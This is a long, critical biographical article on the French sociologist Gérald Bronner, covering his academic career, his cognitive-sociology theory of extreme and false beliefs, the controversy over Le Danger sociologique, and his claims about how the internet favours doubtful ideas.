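# Gérald Bronner: the career and work of a French sociologist of beliefs

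## Who is Gérald Bronner, and how did his academic career develop?

Gérald Bronner (born 1969) is a French sociologist who studies why people adopt false or extreme beliefs. He is a professor at Sorbonne Université in Paris and one of the main French proponents of cognitive sociology, which combines findings on how people reason with the study of social and cultural conditions. He tries to explain the spread of collective beliefs, which are beliefs that many people share, such as rumours, religious doctrines or conspiracy theories.

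Bronner reached a general readership with *La Démocratie des crédules* (The Democracy of the Credulous), his 2013 book on credulity and the internet. It had sold more than 25,000 copies by 2022, according to Walzer's *Le retour « rationaliste » de la sociologie des croyances collectives* (2022), a critical article that draws on several interviews with Bronner. In 2021 President Emmanuel Macron chose him to chair a commission on disinformation, now usually called the Bronner commission.

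### From Nancy to the Sorbonne

Bronner traces his subject to his youth. He told Walzer that as a teenager in Nancy he believed "crazy things", including the end of the world, and that he grew up with two books, a Bible and one about extraterrestrials. At university he meant to become an ethnologist. Then he discovered Max Weber and Raymond Boudon (1934–2013), the French sociologist whose approach he has spent his career extending. He says Boudon taught him that a person can believe crazy things without being crazy. He is telling this story decades later, and it is rather neat, but his debt to Boudon is clear in his published work.

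The best guide to Bronner's posts is the online *Curriculum vitae* from CEFIR, a centre in Quebec that works on radicalisation. A shorter CV on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, lists his degrees. He took his doctorate in sociology in 1995, with a thesis on how aversion to uncertainty affects social life. From 1995 to 1997 he held a temporary teaching and research post at Grenoble 2. He became a *maître de conférences* (tenured lecturer) at Nancy 2 in September 1998. In September 2004 he moved at the same grade to Paris-Sorbonne, where he was also deputy director of the centre for sociological studies from 2005.

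Bronner obtained his habilitation in 2006. This qualification lets French academics supervise doctorates, and most need it to apply for a chair. Boudon, who had not supervised Bronner's doctoral thesis, was present at the habilitation defence. Bronner became a professor at Strasbourg in September 2007 and moved to a chair at Paris Diderot in September 2012.

At Paris Diderot he joined a laboratory for research on future energy sources, an unusual place for a sociologist of belief, and was its deputy director from 2013 to 2015. Working with physicists had some effect on his methods. In 2018 he and two of them published a paper on the search for new kinds of social trace, using conspiracy theorists as the example. His earlier methods had included interviews, surveys and a year of observation inside what he calls a "sect".

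His employer then changed names twice while he remained there. A 2019 government decree merged Paris Diderot with Paris Descartes to form Université de Paris, which replaced both in 2020 and became Université Paris Cité in 2022. Biographies that place him at Paris Diderot, Université de Paris or Université Paris Cité may therefore refer to the same job.

The exact date of Bronner's move to Sorbonne Université is uncertain. The Bronner commission's report, from January 2022, lists him at Université de Paris, as does Curien (2022) in *Dérives de la communication en ligne*, the record of a session on 9 February of that year. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Gérald Bronner* (2022), dated 2 November, lists him as a professor at "Paris-Sorbonne Université". According to Walzer, the Sorbonne appointed him in 2022 to replace the sociologist Philippe Steiner. The most likely month is September,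 when the French academic year starts. The name "Paris-Sorbonne Université" mixes up the names of two universities. Paris-Sorbonne, where Bronner lectured from 2004 to 2007, merged with the science university Pierre et Marie Curie in 2018 to become Sorbonne Université.

His laboratory there, GEMASS, is a joint unit of the university and the CNRS, the national research agency, and descends from a group that Boudon founded. Bronner was still active in it in autumn 2026, when he opened the third season of his public lectures on rationality and critical thinking with a talk on preventing manipulation, as Frenod-Dunand (2026) announced in *Newsletter septembre 2026*.

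### Academies, fellowships and editing

Short biographies often list three memberships together, though they are quite different in kind. The Institut universitaire de France, a fellowship scheme of the higher education ministry, frees selected university teachers from most of their classes for five years so that they can do research. Bronner was a junior member, the category for younger scholars, from 2008 to 2013. *Gérald Bronner*, a biographical note in English from Polytechnique Insights, still lists him as a member, but the dates in his CV are better evidence.

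Bronner was elected to the Académie des technologies on 10 December 2014, according to its annual report for that year, though his CV counts his membership from 2015. The academy is required by law to produce analysis and advice on technologies "and their interaction with society", and ministers may put questions to it. Membership is permanent. A sitting member proposes a candidate, the members vote, and a ministerial decree confirms the result, as the Académie des technologies (2024) explained when it announced a later intake. Bronner was one of fourteen new members. Most came from industry, engineering or the applied sciences, though the intake included another sociologist, Corinne Gendron of the Université du Québec à Montréal.

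The same annual report offers a clue to why the academy wanted him. In March 2014 it had joined two other academies in publicly calling for genetically modified plants to be judged on field results, without ideological preconceptions, and its endowment fund was concerned that technologies too often cause anxiety. Bronner had already written a book against the broad use of the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities should act against a serious risk before science has settled whether it is real. He studied the public reactions that puzzled the academy's engineers, and some of those reactions irritated him too.

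A similar logic probably explains his election to the Académie nationale de médecine, which advises the government on public health. On 26 September 2017, the academy elected him a non-physician correspondent, a rank below full member, in its division for medicine and society (Université Paris Diderot, 2017). The government was then preparing to raise the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from three to eleven, and distrust of vaccines was one of Bronner's standard examples. In 2021, the University of Liège awarded him an honorary doctorate.

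Bronner holds a minority position in his discipline, but his editorial posts give him a say in what a good part of it reads. Since 2005 he has sat on the editorial board of *L'Année sociologique*, the journal that Émile Durkheim founded in the 1890s, and has directed the series "Société et pensées" at the publisher Hermann, which included Boudon's last book, *Le Rouet de Montaigne*. In 2013 he also became an editorial director at Presses universitaires de France (PUF), the country's best-known academic publisher, which has published most of his own books.

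### Boudon's good reasons, and the biases Bronner added

Durkheim and Weber both put collective belief near the centre of sociology. According to Walzer, French sociologists then largely neglected it from the 1950s until Boudon published *L'Idéologie* in 1986. Boudon was the leading French advocate of methodological individualism, which explains social facts by individuals' reasons and actions. To explain a belief, a sociologist using this approach reconstructs what believers know, see around them and infer from it, until the belief looks like one that a sensible person in their place might hold.

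One of Boudon's examples is the false belief that a dance can bring rain. People who dance in the season when rain normally comes will often see rain follow, so if they have no theory of the weather, they have a decent reason to credit the dance. Others usually attribute the belief to irrationality. Boudon extended his argument to moral beliefs, which are not true or false in the same way and which people also tend to dismiss as mere feeling. Bronner summarizes the argument by saying that believers have reasons to believe, which does not mean that they are right to.

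Some mistakes, however, recur in the same direction among people of very different backgrounds, even when they have the information they need. Psychologists call such a systematic error of judgement a cognitive bias. In confirmation bias, for example, someone testing a hunch looks for cases that fit it and neglects cases that could refute it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the study of these errors famous from the 1970s onward, and Bronner's habilitation brought their work into French sociology. Walzer regards this as Bronner's main scientific contribution.

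Bronner describes the resulting cognitive sociology as a hybrid, in which beliefs spread when features of human thought that vary little between societies combine with features of social life that vary a great deal. This protects him, at least in principle, from the charge of reducing society to the brain, but it leaves a tension between explaining beliefs by reasons and explaining them by biases. Boudon's believers could state their reasons if asked, whereas people influenced by a bias are mostly unaware of it. Both explanations can be correct, but they are different in kind, and it matters which one mainly accounts for a given case.

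Bronner has no degree in cognitive science, and Walzer asks whether wide reading and long acquaintance with specialists can make up for that. Bronner replied that he has reservations about naive borrowing from neuroscience and mostly uses results from cognitive psychology. Some specialists approve of how he uses these results. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, for example, praised *Apocalypse cognitive*, Bronner's 2021 book on attention.

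Bronner has broken with his teacher, Boudon, over whether good ideas win in the long run. Late in life Boudon argued that they do, because the reasons for them appeal to people whatever their circumstances, and that public opinion does not go back once such an idea has prevailed. His favourite example was the abolition of the death penalty. In *Apocalypse cognitive*, Bronner (2021) argued that if many minds can converge on a sound argument, they can also converge on a tempting mistake. He uses the term "cognitive market" for the space in which hypotheses, beliefs and knowledge compete for acceptance. Much of his later work depends on his doubt that this competition rewards the best ideas, since it may instead reward the most satisfying ones.

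Bronner disagrees more fundamentally with Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002), whose followers remain a powerful school in French sociology. Bourdieu held that class and upbringing leave people with lasting dispositions, which he called *habitus*. These steer taste and judgement largely without reflection and so help to keep relations of domination in place. To explain why a parent refuses a vaccine, a sociologist of this school would start from the parent's social position and dealings with institutions, whereas Bronner would start from the information the parent had come across and what the parent inferred from it. Bronner credits Bourdieu with convincing descriptions of some social phenomena, but objects that he then passes them off as explanations. Bronner's chief example is the theory of domination.

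He and his former teacher Étienne Géhin set out that objection in *Le Danger sociologique* (2017). Université Paris Diderot described the book in a notice as directed against those who would make sociology a political "combat sport", a phrase that alludes to a well-known documentary about Bourdieu. Bronner says that he practises a minority sociology and gets more recognition from other disciplines than from his own. The two camps are not entirely separate, though. Laurent Cordonier, a Swiss sociologist who works closely with Bronner, considers Bourdieu very important for the cognitive sciences.

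### The main books

Most of the titles and dates below come from the list at the front of *Apocalypse cognitive*, and most of the prize years come from the CEFIR CV.

| Year | Book | Subject | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *L'Incertitude* | A short introduction to uncertainty, which grew out of his thesis | |
| 2003 | *L'Empire des croyances* | Why beliefs survive the progress of science | Prix Adrien Duvand, 2004 |
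| 2007 | *L'Empire de l'erreur* | Cognitive biases as a tool for sociology; the published habilitation | |
| 2009 | *La Pensée extrême* | How ordinary people become fanatics | European Amalfi Prize, 2010 |
| 2010 | *L'Inquiétant Principe de précaution*, with Étienne Géhin | Against the maximal use of the precautionary principle | |
| 2011 | *The Future of Collective Beliefs* | His theory of belief, for readers of English | |
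| 2013 | *La Démocratie des crédules* | Why doubtful ideas do well on a free market of information | Revue des Deux Mondes and Sophie Barluet, 2013; Procope des Lumières and Adrien Duvand, 2014 |
| 2014 | *La Planète des hommes* | A defence of technological risk-taking | Risques, 2015 (see below) |
| 2017 | *Le Danger sociologique*, with Étienne Géhin | Against determinism and militancy in sociology | |
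| 2019 | *Déchéance de rationalité* | A first-person account of defending reason in public life | |
| 2021 | *Apocalypse cognitive* | What people do with the attention that progress has freed | Prix Aujourd'hui, 2021, among others |
| 2023 | *Les Origines* | How far social background makes people who they are | |
| 2025 | *À l'assaut du réel* | The weakening of a shared sense of reality | |

Boudon had suggested the first of these books. Bronner came to think it was a poor book because its two halves did not fit together, and he refused to let it be reissued.

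The records differ on two of Bronner's prizes. According to his CV, the journal *Risques* gave *La Planète des hommes* its 2015 prize, but the list in *Apocalypse cognitive* mentions only an *accessit*, or honourable mention. The honourable mention is probably correct, since authors rarely understate their own awards by mistake. The same list says the Union rationaliste, an association that promotes reason and science, gave its prize to *La Démocratie des crédules*, while according to the CV he received that prize in 2013 for his work as a whole. The number of his books is also unclear. Université Paris Diderot counted fourteen in 2017, besides five collective volumes, and the undated CV lists eighteen.

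Bronner's most recent book, *À l'assaut du réel* (2025, 434 pages), goes beyond his earlier subject. According to PUF's press release, *Après la post-vérité* (2025), Bronner argues that false information first damaged the standing of truth, and that unchecked desires are now shaping what people take to be real.

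## How does Bronner explain extreme and false beliefs?

Bronner holds that fanatics and believers in wild doctrines usually reason much as other people do. His main book on this is *La Pensée extrême* (2009). He had already worked out the core of its argument in *Vie et mort des croyances collectives* (Bronner, 2006), a book on how shared beliefs begin and end. The second edition of *La Pensée extrême* came out in January 2016, after a year of terrorist attacks in France, but it added only a foreword. According to *Compte-rendu* (Mudryk-Cros, 2016), a review in a political psychology journal, Bronner did not want readers to take the book as an attempt to explain those attacks.

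### What makes a belief extreme

For Bronner, fanaticism requires holding a value that is "sociopathic" and holding it unconditionally, so that no consequence counts against it. By "sociopathic" he means that people who follow the value to the end make it impossible for some groups to live together. Many ordinary people meet only one of these conditions. Most would refuse to kill for any reward, which is an unconditional but harmless commitment. Many also share a terrorist's anger at social injustice, but their concern for human life limits what they do.

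Bronner's main example is Yigal Amir, the student who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995. Psychologists at the trial found Amir sane. Bronner reconstructs Amir's reasoning as follows. People must obey God, and the Old Testament, read literally, states God's will. In it, God gives the Jews the land that is now the West Bank, and their ancestors killed to take and keep it. Whoever gives that land away therefore defies God and deserves punishment. Someone who accepts these premises will find the conclusion hard to avoid.

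This seems to invite relativism, since every murderer can give reasons. Bronner replies that the premises are weak, even though nobody can refute them, because they rest on reasons that few outsiders could share. He calls such reasons weakly "transsubjective" and proposes to rank values by this quality instead of calling them true or false. The quality is hard to measure, and Bronner cannot use popularity as the test because he thinks that tempting errors spread well. Boudon did not go this far and saw no more rationality in a terrorist's actions than in a madman's.

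Stupidity and social isolation are no better than madness as general explanations. Bronner cites the ethnologist Maurice Duval, who spent several years studying the Mandarom, a French sect that the press treated as a joke. Duval found that its members had jobs, read newspapers and sent their children to ordinary schools. Bronner also calls the idea that poverty breeds terrorism "simply false". He says that most of the attackers in the IRA, the Red Brigades, the Baader gang and the September 11 plot had degrees and came from comfortable families. His conclusion is too strong, because educated terrorists show that poverty is not necessary for terrorism, but not that it never contributes. He also relies on a newspaper article, and the IRA is a doubtful example because it recruited heavily in working-class districts.

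### When one value stops competing with the others

People often have to weigh one value against another. A person can think lying is wrong and still lie to protect a friend, and anyone who values both liberty and equality has to give up some of each. Bronner calls this weighing "mental commensurability". According to Mudryk-Cros, Bronner supposes an inner arbiter, visible only through its effects, that lets a person consider opposed options together. Cognitive biases can distort this weighing until one set of reasons becomes irrevocable.

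The "paradox of mental incommensurability" arises because fanatics usually keep their other values. Amir knew the commandment against killing, and Bronner imagines him in prison, reading about a sordid murder and feeling as indignant as anyone. He still holds his other values, but one now matters so much more to him that the rest no longer count against it. Bronner's purest example is the *Catechism of a Revolutionary*, a text usually attributed to the nineteenth-century Russian conspirator Sergei Nechaev, in which even friendship depends on a comrade's usefulness to the revolution. Bronner remarks, to provoke, that the fanatic is in a sense more rational than other people because he is more consistent.

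Bronner also tried to measure unconditional commitment. In October 1999 he had 793 students rate, from 0 to 1,000, how indignant they felt about five acts each of theft, lying, murder and torture, ranging from mild to grave. The thefts, for example, ranged from taking food in a supermarket to robbing a beggar. The students' indignation at theft and lying depended a good deal on the circumstances, while their indignation at murder and torture varied much less. Bronner concluded that most people have some unconditional values and resemble fanatics in this respect.

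The conclusion is plausible, but the scale is poorly suited to testing it. About 58% of the students gave the maximum score to stealing a record from a friend, and almost exactly the same share gave it to murdering someone over a large theft. Bronner noticed this and attributed it to the students' habit of judging each item separately. But when so many answers are at the maximum, scores for the worst acts have little room to differ, so the scale itself may explain some of the steadiness he found for murder and torture.

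### How small steps lead into a sect

Bronner wants to know how people come to hold extreme beliefs, which outsiders encounter only when they are fully formed and look absurd. He took an idea from a former member of the Order of the Solar Temple, a group known for its murders and suicides, who compared joining a sect to climbing a staircase whose first steps are all small.

Bronner watched people climb one such staircase during a year among followers of the Indian guru Sri Chinmoy:

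1. Small posters offered free yoga classes and named neither the group nor the guru.
2. The yoga turned into meditation. After class, anyone interested could look at photographs of a spiritual master with Mikhail Gorbachev and Pope John Paul II.
3. At a later session, newcomers heard that this master held all sorts of physical and intellectual records. Some of the records were authentic, which made it easier to believe that he taught meditation at the United Nations.
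4. After several weeks, the group proposed meditating on the master's face in ecstasy.
5. Newcomers could then buy his writings and music, and learn that he had supposedly lifted more than three tonnes with one arm. A certificate vouched for the feat.
6. Only careful readers of those writings would find his claim that he could make elephants levitate.

Members could stay without believing that elephants levitate. But by the time they came across the claim, they had been agreeing for many weeks, and each earlier step had been reasonable given what they knew at the time. The order of the steps also matters, since a poster that mentioned levitating elephants would have drawn few people. Bronner compares the first step to a 1972 American experiment in which a stranger asked passers-by for a small coin. Ten percent gave it when the stranger asked only for the coin, and 40% did when the stranger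 asked for the time first.

In Bronner's work, people don't always come to extreme beliefs gradually. Amir grew up as a rabbi's son and belonged to a violent group whose members already shared his premises, so he had much less left to accept. Conspiracy theories can persuade people faster because they offer what Bronner calls an unveiling effect, in which scattered facts suddenly fit together, as when someone solves a riddle. In *La Pensée extrême* he also gives weight to fear. As Mudryk-Cros summarizes it, people who feel they have lost control of their lives may become convinced, through a closed system of ideas, that they are in charge again. She would have liked emotion to play a bigger part in his explanation, and asks whether it is a hidden part of everyone's reasoning, not just the fanatic's.

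The staircase is the most convincing part of the theory, and probably the most useful, because it helps an observer see where to look. It is less good at explaining who reaches the top. Most people who turn up for free yoga presumably go home after a class or two. They met the same small steps as those who stayed, so something else must explain the difference.

### Elephants without tusks

Bronner had set out the more general theory in two earlier books. *L'Empire des croyances* (2003) contains his full account of the year with Sri Chinmoy's followers and his definition of the cognitive market. He means the comparison with economics fairly literally. Ideas in this market can face competition or hold a monopoly, and the outcome emerges from many individual choices that nobody coordinates. *L'Empire de l'erreur* (2007) added the cognitive biases that skew these choices. People now commonly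 accuse each other of these biases to win arguments online, and Walzer reports that Bronner deplores this.

Bronner often explains beliefs by a bias he calls neglect of sample size, in which people judge a striking event without asking how many chances it had to happen. For example, the astrologer Élisabeth Teissier used to say that she had foreseen the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Her book for that year contained hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong, and the relevant one mentioned accidents with toxic gas around 9 and 22 April.

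Bronner (2007) used the same error in *La résistance au darwinisme* to explain why Darwin's theory convinces so few people. He suspected that religion, the usual explanation for American resistance to the theory, was only part of the reason, and that the secular French were not really Darwinians either. Between November 2005 and January 2006, he and his students asked 60 adults in France why scientists were seeing more and more wild elephant calves born with a gene that prevents tusks from forming. All 60 had passed the baccalauréat and so had been taught the theory at school.

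Tusklessness spreads among elephants because poachers shoot them for their ivory and leave the tuskless ones alone, so the tuskless ones have more of the calves. In China the share of elephants with the gene for tusklessness had risen from the usual 2–5% to 5–10%. Interviewees could offer as many explanations as they liked, and then chose the one they would bet on.

| Explanation | Times mentioned | Final bets |
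|---|---|---|
| Tusks are no longer useful, so they disappear | 33 | 16.5 |
| The species changes to escape the hunters | 22 | 9.5 |
| Food or environment | 28 | 5.5 |
| Natural selection | 16 | 11 |
| Human intervention | 13 | 2 |
| The gene is dominant | 8 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 0.5 |

(Half points are for people who could not decide between two answers. Some would not bet on any.)

The top two rows of the table are examples of what Bronner calls finalism, the idea that a change happens because it serves a purpose. About 72% of the interviewees offered at least one finalist answer, and only 27% thought of natural selection. Nearly 30% described their finalist answer as Darwin's theory. God came up in only one of the 60 interviews, and that interviewee did not favour that explanation.

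Bronner argues that people picture a fixed population of tusked parents that keeps producing tuskless young. It seems to them that such a convenient mutation could not keep happening by chance. They overlook that the parents are changing too and, more generally, how many trials there have been. He argues that this obstacle is the same everywhere, but that culture determines which explanation people turn to instead. A secular French person invokes a vague force of nature, while a religious American invokes intelligent design, the doctrine that a higher will planned living things.

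The French half of this is well supported, at least for one riddle and a small sample mostly from the Paris region, but the American half is an inference, since he interviewed nobody there. The riddle's wording may also have pushed people towards the mistake, because it draws attention to the calves being born and doesn't mention which adults survive. Among the 16 people who had thought of natural selection, it received about 70% of the possible bets. Bronner makes much of this, as if people tend to accept the truth once they can imagine it. But these people had found the answer by themselves and may simply have known more biology. To test his idea, he would have had to give everyone the answer and see who accepted it.

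Bronner also studied how people abandon beliefs. *Contribution à une théorie de l'abandon des croyances* (2004) draws on 142 interviews about giving up Father Christmas. He wanted to test rival explanations of why people stop believing: the story comes to seem inconsistent, it clashes with outside facts, or a competing explanation displaces it. The interviews also covered whether a crisis follows. In 2006 he returned to the subject and analysed the children's belief as he does adult beliefs. It has its "proofs", it is impossible to refute for a time, and holding it is sometimes advantageous. He cautioned that this one case could not settle which explanation is right in general. Father Christmas is an unusual case because the adults who spread the belief expect children to drop it, unlike those who spread the beliefs of a sect.

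### The quarrel over *Le Danger sociologique*

Bronner's interviewees explained tusks by what a species wants. In *Le Danger sociologique* (2017), he and Étienne Géhin accused many French sociologists of a similar mistake, treating "the State", "power" or a social class as if it had intentions. They argue that this "agency bias" leads to stories in which individuals merely carry out what social structures have decided for them. They propose a methodological individualism that draws more on cognitive science.

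The press covered the book widely, and it annoyed many of Bronner's colleagues. Perhaps the fairest review was Coulangeon's *La sociologie sans réductionnisme* (2017). Coulangeon thought the book was much better than its title and agreed that French social scientists have a slightly irrational fear of the cognitive sciences. He found these chapters the richest and most measured part of the book. The authors reject the reduction of thought to neurons, and they even accept that Bourdieu's *habitus* is compatible with research on how experience shapes the brain.

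Coulangeon did not recognize his discipline in Bronner and Géhin's picture of determinism because most sociologists today, he wrote, work with probabilities. Bronner and Géhin point out that Saint-Denis, a poor town near Paris, recorded about 166 offences per 1,000 inhabitants in 2015, against 79 in quiet Annecy. Even if a different person committed each offence, 83% of people in Saint-Denis and 92% in Annecy committed none, and they ask how a determinist could explain so small a gap. Coulangeon answers that most smokers do not die of lung cancer either, and nobody concludes that tobacco is harmless. He seems right, since an offence rate twice as high needs explaining even when most people commit no offence. The same reasoning applies to Bronner's staircase, which also describes a process that most people never complete.

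Bronner had long maintained that criminals are morally responsible only if they acted for reasons and not because causes determined them. In the book's most political claim, he and Géhin added that determinist sociology does harm when it reaches the public. They argued that poor children, especially those from immigrant families, hear that society has already decided they will fail at school, and stop trying. Coulangeon considered the hypothesis interesting but found no evidence for it in the book. Testing it would first require measuring how much of this sociology ten-year-olds encounter.

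Corcuff (2018), a political scientist and self-described activist in the alter-globalization movement, was far harsher in *Controverses dans la sociologie française*. According to Corcuff, the authors did not know the work they attacked, since Bourdieu's determinism was itself probabilistic and left people room to act. He also pointed out that they broke their own rule of strictly separating facts from values by objecting to determinism partly because it weakens merit and responsibility, which are moral notions.

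A passage on conspiracy theories angered Corcuff most. In it, Bronner and Géhin describe a slippery slope from careless talk of collective entities to belief in plots. They grant that it would be unfair to call Bourdieu a conspiracy theorist, but they quote a far-right website that cites him with approval. Corcuff replied that the same text cites Sartre and Camus, and that the site's founder, Alain Soral, has written about Bourdieu with contempt. Corcuff has the stronger argument here, because an author is not responsible for every admirer. He is less convincing when he says that Bronner and Géhin want to turn sociology into a subcontractor of neuroscience, because they explicitly reject neuronal reductionism.

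Bronner and Géhin do not seem to have answered either critic directly. In late 2017 they wrote an article for an issue of the review *Le Débat* on the controversy, but according to Corcuff it only rearranged passages from the book. The article's title, which translates as "The self-fulfilling prophecies of determinist sociology", repeats the claim about harm that they had not tested.

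## What does he say the internet does to belief, and does the evidence support him?

Bronner argues that the internet gives doubtful ideas an advantage over better ones. He made the case at length in *La Démocratie des crédules* (2013). In *Apocalypse cognitive* (2021) he extended it to attention in general, and concluded that people's behaviour online reveals something permanent about the human brain. Later research supports the first argument fairly well, at least for small and very active groups, but it supports the second much less.

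### Why doubtful ideas do well online

Until about 2000, journalists, professors, union leaders and heads of associations decided most of what the public heard. Communication researchers call them gatekeepers. Bronner admits that this arrangement was not very democratic. Since then, the supply of information has grown enormously, and anyone with an account can add to it. Bronner calls these two changes together the deregulation of the cognitive market. Someone with no medical training can now contradict a professor of medicine about vaccines, and may well reach a larger audience.

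The philosopher André Comte-Sponville summarized the 2013 book in his preface to Bronner's *La révolution numérique met-elle en péril notre civilisation ?* (2021), the text of a talk. He pointed out that both changes serve freedom and equality, which democracies cherish. Bronner therefore wants to limit the damage, not reverse the changes.

Some of the damage comes from confirmation bias. A parent who suspects that a vaccine causes some illness will probably search for the two together, and somebody has almost certainly written a page that confirms the suspicion. Before the internet, the parent would have had to look much harder to find one. Bronner says that people build "cognitive islands" in this way and come to accept arguments that would not have persuaded them before. More recently he has put greater weight on mental laziness. He told deputies at the Assemblée nationale in 2022 that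 "lazy thinking" predicts belief in false information better than political views or education do.

Believers are also more motivated than everyone else. Arguments against vaccines are as old as vaccines, but for a long time they mostly stayed within small radical groups. Online, these groups can reach the undecided, and they try harder than their opponents because the subject matters more to them. Bronner's favourite evidence is a map of Facebook pages about vaccines from October 2019. The anti-vaccine pages outnumbered the pro-vaccine ones and had more links to pages that took no side. The map is good evidence of how hard anti-vaccine groups worked and how well placed they were to reach the undecided, but it can't show how many people changed their minds.

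The last mechanism is the argumentative layer cake (*mille-feuille argumentatif*), a pile of individually weak arguments that looks convincing because there are so many of them. In *Apocalypse cognitive*, for example, Bronner counted more than a million YouTube videos defending the flat-Earth theory, and remarked that all the arguments can be refuted but can easily trouble someone unprepared for them.

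A video might present forty such arguments that the Earth is flat. For example, the horizon looks flat from a beach, nobody feels the Earth turning, pilots don't keep dipping the nose of the plane to follow the curve, and photographs show distant towers that should be below the horizon. Each argument has an answer, but the answers require different knowledge, such as the size of the Earth, why we can't feel steady motion and how air bends light. The presenter needs ten seconds for each argument, while a physicist might need five minutes for each reply. Physicists also have little to gain from spending a weekend on replies, so few do.

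Arithmetic (not Bronner's) shows why the pile of arguments persuades. If a viewer gives each of the forty arguments only a 5% chance of being sound, and the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. But treating them as independent is a mistake, because the same people collected them all to support a conclusion they already held. Each argument that fails should therefore lower the viewer's confidence in the others.

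At a public event in October 2025, Bronner told his audience that they would lose a debate with a conspiracy theorist, who would be more motivated and so have more arguments (Institut Louis Bachelier's *Back to Future Conversations*, 2025). He had said in 2021 that contradicting believers with facts rarely converts them, and in about 30% of cases makes them want to share their belief again. But he doesn't think replying is useless, because a quick and visible reply can still reach the undecided.

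### Eight times more brain time

*Apocalypse cognitive* starts with the good news that people have more free time. Bronner defines available brain time as what is left of the day after work, housework and biological needs such as sleep, and estimates that France has about eight times as much of it as at the start of the nineteenth century. People worked twice as much then, and he credits the change to labour laws, paid holidays and higher productivity.

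The eightfold estimate is a total for the whole country, so it includes population growth. The French population has slightly more than doubled since 1800, so the gain for each person is closer to three or four times. In *Le biais Bronner ou la reductio ad cerebrum* (2021), the sociologist Dominique Boullier also objected to the starting date, arguing that 1800 falls in the industrial revolution and that medieval workers had so many religious holidays that they worked less over the year than people did in the twentieth century. Free time has certainly grown since 1800, but "eight times" is less precise than it sounds.

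Bronner expects artificial intelligence to free still more time. In *L'apocalypse, c'est maintenant ?* (2022), a mostly admiring review, Masingue explains that Bronner expects machines to take over some mental tasks, as they earlier took over physical ones. One heading in Bronner's book is the date 11 May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Bronner does not treat the handover of mental work as a disaster. He thinks people could spend the freed time on quantum physics or on cat videos, and he calls the choice the most political question there is.

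The supply of information has meanwhile grown even faster, though his figures for it are inconsistent. He has said several times that humanity produced 90% of all available information in the previous two years. According to Masingue, he writes in the book that the total has doubled every two years since 2013, which would mean that only half of it was produced in the previous two years.

### What wins attention

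Bronner thinks the internet has become like a noisy party on a worldwide scale. At a party, people can follow one conversation and ignore the rest until somebody across the room says their name. Online, nobody can attend to everything, so people notice what their brains pick out without effort: sex, conflict, fear and anything about themselves. Content producers compete for attention and learn to supply these things.

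His evidence is uneven. On sex, he says that pornographic videos are by far the most watched in the world, and that erotic services soon took up half the traffic on the Minitel, the French online network that preceded the web. Anger worries him more, and he cites studies of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and of American users in which angry messages spread most. On fear, he relies on research showing that people overestimate small risks. He suggests that nervous ancestors were more likely to survive because those who ran from every rustle in the bushes also ran from the occasional predator, but concedes that this explanation is fairly speculative. He is also a little careless with details. In June 2021 he said that people judge an approaching object 100 metres away to be at 60 metres, but Curien's record of a talk in February 2022 gives the figure as 80.

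To study conflict, he looked at when people searched Google for well-known names. Searches for the rapper Booba peaked when he fought another rapper in an airport, and searches for the former prime minister Manuel Valls peaked when someone slapped him. Searches for the philosopher Alain Finkielkraut peaked when protesters threw him out of a gathering and again when others abused him in the street. These examples prove little, because any sudden event can produce a peak. The method can't measure what share of people's attention goes to conflict overall, and Bronner himself calls his use of such data rather homemade.

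A more direct test came from France in autumn 2026. *TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?* (2026), from TikTok pour la science, analysed 964,000 TikTok videos about two waves of protest. Violence did not dominate what people watched, even though one wave included serious clashes. Videos that showed violence drew 14% of the views, compared with 32% for the protesters' demands and 31% for humour. Anger, at 28%, was barely ahead of joy, pride and hope, at 26%. (A video could belong to several categories.) We can't tell from these totals whether a violent video gets more views than a peaceful one, since the totals also depend on how many there were of each.

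The book's title uses "apocalypse" in its Greek sense of revelation. Bronner argues that the traces people leave online reveal tastes they would rather not admit. He rejects the response that denies these tastes and blames capitalism or the media for corrupting people, which he calls the myth of "denatured man". He also rejects the populist response, which treats these impulses as the authentic voice of the people. He wants people to accept that they have such impulses but are also capable of more.

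### Two figures that changed along the way

Bronner often says that false news is six times more viral than true news. The figure comes from a 2018 *Science* article by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral on about 126,000 stories shared on Twitter. They found that a true story took about six times as long as a false one to reach 1,500 people. The difference in sharing was much smaller than this difference in speed, as people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Bronner stays closer to the finding in his book than in his talks, writing that false information travels six times faster.

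The sample also included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so the true ones were claims that somebody had found doubtful enough to check, and ordinary accurate news was mostly absent. Other researchers, using different definitions, have found that false and reliable news spread about equally well.

Bronner concluded in the book that credulity has a competitive advantage. Boullier replied that the *Science* team explained the difference by novelty, and that novelty has nothing to do with credulity. Both claims go further than the study supports. Vosoughi and his colleagues measured retweets, and people may retweet a story they do not believe. The team found that false stories were more novel and provoked more surprise, but did not claim to have proved that novelty caused the sharing. In February 2022 Bronner gave a fuller explanation that included part of Boullier's point. He said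 that false stories surprise people and, at the same time, agree with their intuitions.

His other figure is harder to trace. In 2022 he told the deputies that 1% of social media users publish 33% of the content, citing recent studies he did not name. In the October 2025 talk this became 33% of *visible* content, often the most polarized. Two pieces of research from 2022 come close to his figure: *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, an analysis of Reddit comments, and *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, an article by Hindman, Lubin and Davis in *The Atlantic*.

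| Source | Who | What they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Bronner, November 2022 | 1% of social media users | 33% of content published |
| Bronner, October 2025 | 1% of accounts | 33% of visible content |
| Reddit analysis | The 3.1% of commenting accounts with at least one toxic comment | 33.3% of comments |
| Hindman and colleagues | The most active 1% of accounts | 35% of the interactions they observed on Facebook |

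Neither source matches his claim. The first has his 33% but for three times as many accounts, and the second has his 1% but counts interactions, not content. He may have merged the two or had another study in mind. The version with "visible" content is the weakest, because neither source measured what people saw.

The Reddit figure is also easy to misread. Those accounts wrote a third of the comments, but fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic, and only 0.8% of all Reddit comments were. Claire Robertson and her colleagues wrote in a 2024 review, in a passage quoted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours in *social media makes you weird* (2024), that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. A reader could take this to mean that a third of social media is toxic.

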